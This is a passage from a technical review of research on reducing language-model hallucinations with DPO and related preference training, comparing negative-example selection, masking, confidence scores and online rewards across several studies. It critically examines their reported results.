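So the margin roughly doubles the initial weight of these pairs compared with the other 25,000, and it keeps that weight from shrinking. The loss becomes almost linear, so it keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two responses however wide the gap already is. This also removes DPO's usual check on lowering the probability of both responses. A very low learning rate and a limit of three passes over the data presumably kept the model from drifting too far. The benefit levels off at high values of $\lambda$ because the starting weight is already close to its maximum of 1: at β = 0.1, it is 0.73 for a margin of 10 and 0.993 for a margin of 50. Counting these pairs twice in standard DPO would be simpler and might achieve some of the same effect, but the paper's ablations don't include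 it.

### Results on seven models

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers to held-out questions from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5:

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | DPO with flipping | DPO with margin | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
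| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | – | – | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | – | – | 0.300 |

Standard DPO on the pairs in their original order made five of the seven models worse. Flipping the misordered pairs undid most of that damage, but clearly improved on the starting model only for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B. The margin accounts for much of the remaining improvement, except in Gemma-2-9B, where flipping alone did slightly better than the full method. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three reported measures, which could be a copying error.

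Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO "consistently improves factuality" relative to both the base models and standard DPO. It did better than standard DPO on all seven models, but Gemma-2-2B did worse than its base model. Its hallucination rate rose from 0.098 to 0.116, and its average factuality score fell from 7.50 to 7.30. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, Gemma-2-2B gave nine more bad answers than before and Gemma-2-9B gave two fewer, and both changes could be due to chance. The gains in the other five models are much too large to be due to chance, and those for Llama-3.2-1B held up over three random seeds.

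Chaduvula and colleagues observe that larger models gained more, but in the summarization experiment smaller models did. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of model size. Chaduvula and colleagues' seven models come from three families, and the two Gemma models changed little at either size. The Qwen2.5 summarizers were all from one family, but the larger ones had almost no errors to remove.

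It is odd to include the 10,000 pairs with two hallucinated responses, since training on them makes one false answer more likely than another. Chaduvula and colleagues removed these pairs in one test and concluded that keeping them gives better results, but their numbers are mixed. Without the pairs, the hallucination rate was higher for Qwen2.5-14B (0.024), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B but lower for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the average factuality score was higher for four of the five models. The extra pairs may therefore not matter much.

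### The same judge for training and testing

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the main test. A model trained this way learns to produce what GPT-4o-mini labels as factual, including any mistakes in those labels, and the test would count those mistakes as progress. If GPT-4o-mini has learned something false, it would make the same error in both roles, even though the labelling prompt is extremely strict and the scoring prompt tells the judge not to be a harsh critic.

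Chaduvula and colleagues compared the judge with human ratings on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. This supports the scores in general, but it does not rule out that the judge overrates the F-DPO models in particular.

The factuality score evidently measures something broader than factual accuracy, and some of F-DPO's improvement may come from more frequent refusals. In one of the paper's own examples, the prompt asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The standard DPO model complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its response a factuality score of 1 on the grounds that it promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. Another example, about hiding a divorce settlement from lawyers, had a similar result.

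The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA partly answers this, because it needs no judge. Its questions tempt people into common misconceptions, and the test checks which of the prepared answers has the highest probability under the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of questions where the most probable answer was correct rose from 0.500 to 0.585 with F-DPO and fell to 0.472 with standard DPO. F-DPO also raised the share of probability given to true answers rather than false ones from 0.357 to 0.531.

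So the training did more than teach GPT-4o-mini's preferences, at least in this model. But this was the only one of the seven models tested this way, and it had the lowest hallucination rate on the main test. The multiple-choice format also measures the relative probabilities of fixed texts, which is what DPO trains. When the model wrote its own answers, their word overlap with the truthful reference answers fell slightly, from a ROUGE-L of 0.315 to 0.306. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise answers, which is possible, since word overlap is a poor guide to truth. A third multiple-choice measure has the same value as the first in every row of the results, although the two should measure different things, so at least one column may be wrong.

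F-DPO reduced hallucinations much less on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. Three of the seven models hallucinated slightly more after F-DPO than before any training. These included Qwen3-8B, whose hallucination rate had the largest absolute drop on the main test, from 0.424 to 0.084. On AlpacaEval its rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 hallucinated answers to 24. The rates were already low, which left little room for improvement, but the fivefold reduction did not carry over to these instructions.

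## How hard should a negative be?

Standard DPO gives every pair the same starting weight, however likely the model already finds the false text. Whoever builds the dataset therefore decides how hard the examples are. A natural measure of difficulty is the gap

$$g = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y'|}\log p_\theta(y' \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the correct text, $y'$ is the negative, and $|y|$ and $|y'|$ are their lengths in tokens. Without the division, a long text would look unlikely merely because it is long. A *hard negative* is one that the model finds nearly as likely as the correct text, or likelier, so that $g$ is close to zero or below it.

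The owl summary has 16 words. Suppose each is one token, the model gives "Flintshire" a probability of 0.5, and a swap changes only the probability of the place name:

| Negative | Probability of the new name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "found emaciated in RSPCA" | 0.0001 | 0.53 |
| "found emaciated in Bettisfield" | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The first pair is easy and the second is hard, but the gap also depends on what fraction of the text is wrong. In an abstract of 216 tokens, a swap as absurd as the first would produce a gap of only 0.04, so the negative would count as harder than the Bettisfield sentence.

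### Choosing from 66 candidates

*What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, by Griffin Adams and colleagues, is probably the most controlled study of difficulty. They used PRIMERA, a summarizer for long documents that is now far out of date, and three datasets of hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. For each document they built a pool of 66 candidate summaries. The six correct ones were the reference and five paraphrases of it by GPT-3. In the other 60, a language model had refilled 25% or 75% of the noun phrases, or a program had swapped 50% or 100% of the names and numbers.

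Only four candidates fit into memory at once, so the researchers picked two correct and two corrupted ones per document. They tried nine rules for picking and trained a separate model with each, using cross-entropy plus a contrastive loss like Cao and Wang's. The "hard" rule selected the corrupted texts to which the model assigned the highest probability and the correct texts to which it assigned the lowest, while the "easy" rule did the reverse.

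The table shows the gain in faithfulness for four of the rules, in standard deviations of the scores before this stage of training. Each score combines three automatic metrics.

| Rule | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Least varied wording | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

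Choosing hard negatives gave the best average of the nine rules, and choosing easy ones gave the worst. But most of the hard rule's lead comes from the chemistry dataset. On the other two datasets, it would rank sixth of nine, and on the hospital records it did no better than the easy rule. The metrics may partly explain the hospital result. One of them gave the hospital references and every kind of corrupted version the same average score, 0.52, so it could hardly have detected an improvement.

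On the chemistry data, the average gap before training correlated at −0.91 with faithfulness afterwards, so smaller gaps went with larger gains. This correlation was presumably calculated from only nine points, one for each rule. The correlation was weaker on the other datasets.

Adams and colleagues claim only to have found trends, because they could not hold everything else constant. For example, the hard rule changes the correct texts as well as the corrupted ones. Likely texts may also contain fewer edits or copy more from the source, and either could affect the result. Length may also be a confounder, since longer summaries scored lower on faithfulness (a correlation of −0.75).

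### What the chemists found

Four of the study's authors, all with doctorates in chemistry-related fields, also read abstracts that three of the models had written for 25 chemistry papers. They marked the errors and ranked the three abstracts of each paper by relevance, where 1 is best:

| Model | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Total | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
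| Trained for relevance | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Trained on hard negatives | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Hard negatives reduced the number of errors by about 40% but also slightly reduced relevance. Relevance fell further on the automatic measure, by 0.233 standard deviations, the biggest drop for any rule on the chemistry data.

Some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims. The chemists counted errors per abstract, not per claim, and in the one example that the paper prints in full, the hard-negative model's abstract is about half as long as the original model's. The chemists also did not read any abstracts from the model trained on easy negatives, so their counts are evidence that this kind of training can reduce errors, but not that hard negatives reduce them more than easy ones. That comparison depends entirely on the automatic metrics. In the doctoral thesis *Generating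 Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) acknowledges that the earlier work relied heavily on these metrics, and reports that existing metrics missed errors that experts later found in hospital summaries.

### Making the errors worse on purpose

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) have the opposite concern, that the rejected response in ordinary preference data is sometimes as good as the chosen one, so they make the rejected responses worse.

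The prompts and good answers come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts and four answers to each. The model to be trained rewrites each good answer to include one of three kinds of error: a wrong fact or calculation, a flaw in the reasoning, or made-up information. Training then uses KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labeled good or bad and does not need pairs. Using DPO instead lowered the average score across all tests slightly, from 70.2 to 69.4.

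The scores below are the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA:

| Model | Before training | Original rejected answers | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.5 | 31.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 |

Injected errors helped the three smaller models a lot but barely helped the 14B model. Inventions were the most useful single error type for the 7B model, which scored 60.8 with them alone. Rao and colleagues note that injecting inventions tends to produce noticeably shorter outputs, so length may have helped separate good answers from bad.

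They also varied how severe the errors were, by asking for anything from a few errors ("minor") to an almost entirely incorrect answer ("critical"). Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the quality of the resulting negatives:

| Severity | Quality of the negatives | TruthfulQA score of the trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 7.30 | 49.8 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 52.3 |
| Major | 6.51 | 55.6 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 45.7 |

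Rao and colleagues conclude that negatives need recognizable errors.

### Severity is not likelihood

This does not necessarily contradict the chemistry result, where the best negatives were the ones to which the model assigned the highest probability. Rao and colleagues set the severity with a prompt and did not measure how probable the resulting negatives were under the model, and a more severe negative can also be more probable. For example, "A rare barn owl found injured in Bettisfield has died, the RSPCA have said" contains four errors, all of them plausible, while "Found emaciated in RSPCA" contains only one, but hardly any model would write it.

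The two studies also cover different ranges of error. Even the lightest corruption in Adams and colleagues' pool replaced a quarter of the noun phrases or half of the names and numbers, which Rao and colleagues might well have called major. No candidate was an abstract with a single wrong name. So the "hard" negatives on the chemistry papers probably contained many fairly plausible errors, which fits the *SeaPO* results quite well. The studies also agree that models learned little from the other extreme, whether almost entirely wrong answers or very unlikely summaries.

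The quality of the injected errors also matters. The 7B model's TruthfulQA score rose to only 44.8 when a 1.5B model wrote the errors, but to 60.2 when either the 7B model itself or a 72B model wrote them. The 1.5B model may have written clumsy errors or often failed to insert any. Measuring the likelihood gap for each set of negatives would help explain these differences and take little computing.

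### A dial from true to absurd

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) varies the negatives on a continuous scale, set by a probability $\alpha$. One of its tasks is to describe highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. The researchers fine-tune a model on half of the data, then use it to write negatives for the other half. While it writes, each token has probability $\alpha$ of coming from the original model, which cannot see the table. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference to the negative.

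For a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874, the method produced these negatives:

| α | What the negative says |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was the 76th governor, in 1874 |
| 0.2 | He was the 19th and final governor, from 1874 to 1876 |
| 0.5 | He was the 7th governor, from December 1974, and a US Representative |
| 0.9 | A string of Latin species names |

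With Llama-2-7B, low values of $\alpha$ made both the reference and the negative less likely during training, and the model began to repeat itself. At high values, the model could distinguish the two texts so easily that it ended up no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, and the same pattern appeared on summaries of chat conversations. In that range, about half of the tokens come from a model that has not seen the source, so the best negatives were badly wrong but still on topic. Five annotators judged descriptions from a model trained with a value in this range more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 40% of 125 cases and less faithful in 15%.

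When $\alpha$ is zero, the rejected text is the model's usual output, which is often correct, as it is for Chamberlain. Training fails at the low end because it makes these good sentences less likely along with the bad ones. Adams and colleagues' contrastive loss carries less of this risk, because it pushes representations apart instead of directly lowering the probability of the negative, and the cross-entropy term keeps the reference likely. Very hard negatives may therefore be safer with that loss than with DPO.

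### Starting with the easy ones

Researchers can start with easy negatives and work up to hard ones. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) did this with injected errors in *Teaching with Lies*. They used DPO to train Llama 3.2 models to detect false answers, with 17,000 pairs from two benchmarks, one of them medical. A fact checker estimated how well the context supports each false answer. The researchers dropped those scoring below 0.25 as too easy and presented the rest from least to most supported.

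With this order, the 3B model reached an F1 of 0.76 on the medical benchmark and 0.75 on the general one, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for random selection. The 1B model's F1 also rose, from 0.53 to 0.66 and from 0.45 to 0.61. But its accuracy was only 53% and 47%, about the same as guessing, so it had probably just learned to flag more answers.

The hardest examples were useful to the 3B model. Removing all false answers with a support score above 0.75 lowered its average F1 from 0.74 to 0.71, while removing those below 0.25 raised it to 0.76. With no examples removed, ordered training still scored well above random selection (0.74 versus 0.66), so the order itself seems to help. However, each setting has only one reported result, and Pandit and colleagues did not test whether the trained models write fewer false answers themselves.

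*PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a more targeted second round, again for a detector. The researchers first trained the detector on hallucinations that GPT-4 had located in model-written summaries. They then generated new examples of the kinds of errors it missed, such as slightly altered details and claims that the source suggests but does not state. Difficulty here depends on the weaknesses of the model being trained, as it does with the likelihood gap.

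For models that write answers, the evidence comes from general chat data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, define a hard pair as one whose two responses received similar ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the results got worse as the ratings got closer. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard worked better than a random order. Replacing DPO on the hardest pairs with ordinary cross-entropy training on the chosen responses alone worked better still. That is less attractive for factual errors, because it discards the information about which claim is false. Pairs with similar ratings may also have no clear winner, whereas a factual-error pair has a correct answer, such as Flintshire rather than Bettisfield, however similar the sentences look.

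### When the likeliest errors are true

Choosing likely negatives is risky if some of the injected errors are mislabelled, because a good model tends to assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 negatives are still true after the edit, and someone keeps the 100 that are most likely under the model. These might include 40 of the true texts and 60 of the 900 false ones, which would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 40%. In the owl sentence, the most likely replacement for "Flintshire" could easily be "north Wales", which would leave the sentence true.

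Many of the negatives in Adams and colleagues' pool may have contained no real error. An automatic checker gave the chemistry references an average support score of 0.76, and the versions with a quarter of their noun phrases removed and refilled scored 0.75. Either the checker missed most of the errors, or many of the new phrases were true or harmless.

Discarding every hard pair would be a mistake. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) sorted general preference pairs by a model's loss on them and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40%. This should have helped a lot if most of those labels were wrong, but the gain was marginal. Larger models could also use more of the hard pairs.

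Some likely errors are also the ones training most needs to remove. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn hallucinations", in which a model gives the same false answer with high confidence every time. A negative containing such an answer would have a gap well below zero.

Mathematics largely avoids the labelling problem, because a program can check the final answer. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), harder negatives consistently produced better models on school mathematics problems. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) used a verifier to score about 600,000 solutions, discarded the hopelessly wrong ones, and built about 10,000 pairs with moderately wrong negatives.

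It makes sense to confirm that a factual-error negative is false before selecting it for its likelihood. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) proposes keeping a pair of summaries only if several metrics all agree on which is better. This should remove many wrong labels, but it also removes real errors subtle enough for the metrics to disagree about, which likely include some of the hardest negatives.

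## How are negatives found in a model's own long answers?

A model's own false answers are hard negatives almost automatically, because the model gave them enough probability to write them. Researchers don't have to invent the errors, but they do have to find them among the true statements in a long answer. They therefore sample several answers to the same question and rank them with a verifier, which produces *sampled-and-verified pairs*. Most of this work concerns biographies and similar answers that the model writes from memory, without a source document, so the aim is factuality rather than faithfulness.

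### From one prompt to 45 pairs

Tian and colleagues set the pattern in 2023. For a prompt such as "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma", their method works in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers from the model.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into separate claims. In their illustration, one answer calls Ma a renowned flutist, born in Paris in 1951.
3. Check each claim against Ma's Wikipedia article. Paris passes, but the instrument and the year fail, because Ma is a cellist born in 1955.
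4. Score each answer by its claim-level precision. For every two answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the biography training set yield up to 13,320 pairs without any human labelling.

Suppose answers A and B each make 20 claims, and A is preferred because 14 of its claims (70%) are true, compared with 9 (45%) of B's. DPO then makes A's six false claims more likely along with its 14 true ones, and B's nine true claims less likely along with its 11 false ones. It therefore pushes 15 of the 40 claims in the wrong direction. The method relies on averages, since true claims appear more often in the chosen answers over thousands of pairs. These numbers are realistic. Llama-1 7B, one of the models in the study, averaged 13.8 correct and 12.2 incorrect claims per biography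 before DPO.

The labels are also relative, so training still pushes a mostly false answer upward if most of the others are worse. Because all pairs start with the same weight, the initial push on an answer is proportional to the number of answers that score lower minus the number that score higher. For ten answers with different scores, this gives +9 for the best, +7 for the next, and so on down to −9. Some later work uses only the best and worst answers, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for its DPO data.

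### Two ways to score a claim

Tian and colleagues tested the Wikipedia check above and a second score that uses a model's confidence instead of an outside source. For the second score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a model answers it 20 times. The program groups equivalent answers, and the share in the largest group is the claim's score. The question needs to be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half. The long answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

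They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on biographies and on questions about medical conditions, and tested them on people and conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with the share correct in brackets:

| Model and task | Before DPO | DPO, Wikipedia score | DPO, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 and 12.2 (57%) | 14.8 and 3.8 (81%) | 10.6 and 2.9 (78%) |
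| Llama-1, medicine | 10.8 and 6.3 (63%) | 10.9 and 4.5 (71%) | 12.3 and 6.9 (64%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 and 5.2 (70%) | 17.1 and 2.0 (90%) | 11.3 and 2.1 (85%) |
| Llama-2, medicine | 11.8 and 6.8 (64%) | 12.5 and 3.5 (78%) | 11.4 and 4.8 (70%) |

With the Wikipedia score, the number of errors fell in every row and the number of correct claims rose at least slightly, so the models did not simply learn to write less. Human raters who checked Llama-1's answers against Wikipedia also found a large improvement, from 58% to 85% correct on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medicine. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama-1 model less conversational than the untrained one on 77.5% of 40 questions.

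Tian and colleagues' main result is an error rate 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat version of the model. But the two models were trained differently. When the researchers applied their method to Llama-2-Chat itself, the error rate fell by about a third on biographies (from 25% to 17%) and by about an eighth on medical questions (from 36% to 32%).

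### What a confidence score can teach

Training with the confidence score can teach a model to stop guessing. If the 20 answers about Ma's birth year are scattered and the largest group has seven, the year scores 0.35. If all 20 answers about the instrument are "cello", the instrument scores 1. Answers limited to facts the model knows well are then preferred in their pairs. This can remove many errors without any new information. On biographies, it cut Llama-1's incorrect claims from 12.2 to 2.9 per biography, but it also removed about three correct claims, presumably facts that the model knew but was unsure of.

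This method can't correct a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. If 19 of the 20 answers give 1951, the false year scores 0.95, as high as many true facts, and training may make it even more likely. More resampling doesn't expose these "stubborn" errors.

Another weakness of the score, as Tian and colleagues describe it, is that it equals the share of follow-up answers in the largest group, whether or not the original claim belongs to that group. If an answer says that Ma is a flutist and all 20 follow-up answers say "cello", the false claim gets a perfect score. The score therefore measures how consistently the model answers a question rather than whether its answers agree with the claim. Checking that the claim matches the largest group would fix this. Also, the 20 answers always came from Llama-1, even when the model being trained was Llama-2.

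The score may suit medicine less well because many medical questions have several right answers. A model asked for a symptom of stroke could give five different ones, all true, and appear unsure. This might explain why Llama-1 improved by only one percentage point on medicine and made slightly more errors than before.

Checking against an outside source can reveal a confident falsehood, but the model may still not learn the correction from the pairs. If all ten biographies give Ma's birth year as 1951, no pair contrasts it with the correct year, 1955. At best, another sample leaves out the year, and the model learns to omit it.

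Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, instead teach the model to express doubt. Their model lists its claims with a confidence for each, and a verifier checks them against web search results. Both responses in a DPO pair contain the same claims, but in the chosen one a larger model has corrected the confidence to above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near zero for unsupported ones. At test time, a program drops claims whose confidence is below a threshold. This training can lower the model's high confidence in a false claim even if the model never produces the right answer.

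This DPO stage raised accuracy on biographies from 49.2% to 64.7%. Since the claims in each pair are identical, most of the gain presumably comes from dropping doubtful claims. The confidences are still only a rough guide to which claims are true. Between the original model and the fully trained one, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher confidence than a random false one rose from 54% to 67% on FactBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, but fell from 69% to 68% on biographies.

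### When better answers make the model worse

It seems natural to improve the pairs by giving the model better chosen answers, for example ones written with access to Wikipedia. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that this made the model much worse. They trained Llama-2 7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others:

| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
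|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Original, with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, own answers ranked by a fact checker | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, answers with documents over answers without | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The answers written with documents were the most accurate, but DPO on them produced the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues think this is because the answers contain facts the model doesn't know. Suppose the chosen biography gives an obscure actor's exact birth date. The model can't work out the date, but it can learn that a good biography includes one, so it guesses a date when asked about another obscure actor.

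The chosen and rejected answers also differed in style, which may have made this worse. Every chosen answer came from the system with documents and every rejected one from the system without, so the model could lower its loss by imitating the more detailed style of the chosen answers. The trained model wrote about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the original, but the number of correct claims fell.

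*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When only the chosen answers had been written with a reference document, the share of correct sentences fell from 49% to 39%, and the total number of sentences on the test set rose from 937 to 2,224. Training on pairs in which a different model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both answers raised the share to 59%, while pairs of Llama's own answers raised it to 78%.

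Lin and colleagues built their full method around this finding and applied it to Llama-2 70B with general instructions. They first asked a model whether each instruction called for facts. For those that did, the first stage of fine-tuning used the model's own answers instead of human-written ones. The second stage added 3,315 factuality pairs to the usual preference pairs for helpfulness. Each factuality pair consisted of the most and least accurate of four sampled answers. They discarded a pair if its two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

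The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 42.3% with standard training to 47.9%. Most of that gain came from the first stage, which uses no negatives. Adding the factuality pairs to that stage raised the share from 46.3% to 47.9%. The pairs helped more on two sets of general factual questions, raising the share from 43.9% to 48.7% on one and from 55.0% to 58.9% on the other.

The usual helpfulness pairs have the opposite effect because they favour long, detailed answers. After the first stage alone, 49.5% of the claims in biographies were correct, a higher share than in the finished model, but the finished model wrote about 54 claims per biography instead of 39. For a little-known actress, Marianne McAndrew, the finished model gave a relatively short answer, while the model trained with standard DPO gave a detailed one with many errors.

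### Masking the sentences that point the wrong way

Gu and colleagues address the 15 claims in our example that get a push in the wrong direction. Their verifier, ANAH-v2, marks each sentence as correct or hallucinated. The loss then counts only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\sum_{i \in C_w} \delta_i - \sum_{j \in F_l} \delta_j\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

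$C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the chosen answer, and $F_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one. $\delta_i$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of sentence $i$, given the prompt and the sentences before it. The other sentences remain in the text as context, but training no longer directly changes their probability. If every claim in the example had its own sentence, the loss would keep 14 sentences from A and 11 from B.

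In practice, one sentence often mixes true and false claims, so masking whole sentences removes only part of the problem.

Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested on 177 questions about other topics. These are the shares judged correct by two evaluators, by sentence for ANAH-v2 and by claim for FActScore:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
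| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with masks | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Masking improved scores on both evaluators. The total gain was 28 percentage points on ANAH-v2, which also labelled the training data, but only 6 on FActScore. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from fitting ANAH-v2's particular judgments.

The choice of verifier mattered about as much as the mask. When pairs were ranked by FActScore, as in Tian and colleagues' method, ordinary DPO scored 56.8% on ANAH-v2 instead of 68.4%. It did slightly worse even on FActScore, at 22.7%.

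On biographies, which were not part of the training data, the masked model's score rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. It improved by making fewer claims, with incorrect ones falling from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method scored 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct claims.

### Does the training reach new topics?

All the topics in Gu and colleagues' test were new, so the model can't have improved by memorizing corrections. They also found that the variety of topics matters more than the number of questions per topic. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

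They suggest that a model stores topics as a kind of network and tends to confuse neighbouring ones, so training on one topic would also help it distinguish nearby topics. To test this, they sorted the training topics by distance from the test topics and trained on either the near half or the far half. When they measured distance with Llama's own representations, the near half gave 73.4% and the far half 68.9%. With representations from other models, the difference was less than one point, about the same as between two random halves. InternLM showed a similar but smaller effect, with 67.4% for the near half and 65.0% for the far half.

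This fits the idea of a model-specific network, but also a simpler explanation. A model may learn how reliable its memory is for certain kinds of subjects and apply this to subjects it represents similarly.

Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge, not just its choice among possible answers. Their evidence is that the trained model still scored higher when they took the best of 256 samples per question, with 94.1% against 81.0% before training. With one sample, the scores were 70.7% and 47.8%. I don't find this convincing. The gap narrowed from 23 points to 13, and the score is the share of correct sentences, so a model that had only learned to leave out doubtful material would also score higher.

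### Why answers get shorter

A model can raise its claim-level precision by deleting false claims. If answer A drops three of its six false claims, it has 14 true claims out of 17, and its score rises from 70% to 82%. More accurate answers, and therefore the chosen answers in the pairs, tend to be shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO can exploit this and produce much shorter answers. Length is then a response-only cue, since the model can use it to tell which answer was chosen without knowing which claims are true.

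Their solution is to restrict the pairs. They sample ten answers for each of about 4,000 prompts and take the pair with the largest difference in precision, subject to two limits. The difference must exceed 0.1, so that the pair carries a clear signal. The lengths must satisfy

$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1,$$

where $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. An answer of 400 words can beat one of 420 but not one of 500. If no pair meets both limits, they drop the prompt, which leaves about 3,700 pairs.

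Training does not always shorten answers, even without such a limit. When Lin and colleagues trained only on factuality pairs, biographies became about 4% shorter, but answers to the two sets of general questions became more than 20% longer. Tian and colleagues' Llama-2 model made more correct claims after training than before.

### Scoring new answers during training

The pairs in DPO are fixed before training starts, so they gradually stop resembling what the model writes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each gets a score immediately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a version of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt (here four) and makes those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The below-average answers serve as negatives without being paired with specific better answers.

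A score for precision alone would invite short answers, and adding a bonus for detail would invite padding. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. The reward for a properly formatted answer therefore has three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, J.$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Because of the added 1, an answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5 on the first part, while an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91.

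The model was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to reason before it answers. These are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's:

| Training | Share correct | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on its most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
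| The same, then online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, then online, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| The same, then online, precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO on fixed pairs was as accurate as the main online model in the last row, but the online model's answers were better. Much of that advantage came from the judge rather than from online training. With precision as the only reward, the online model's win rate was 43.5%, about six points above DPO's. Adding the judge raised it by another 11 points. Selecting the DPO pairs for quality as well as precision might have closed part of the gap, but the comparison didn't test this.

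Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a larger advantage for online training. Their reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The share of incorrect claims fell to 51.7% with an online reward for precision, and to 66.9% with DPO on pairs matched for length. However, the all-or-nothing reward does not penalize an invented detail if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it.

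### Attempts to repeat the gains

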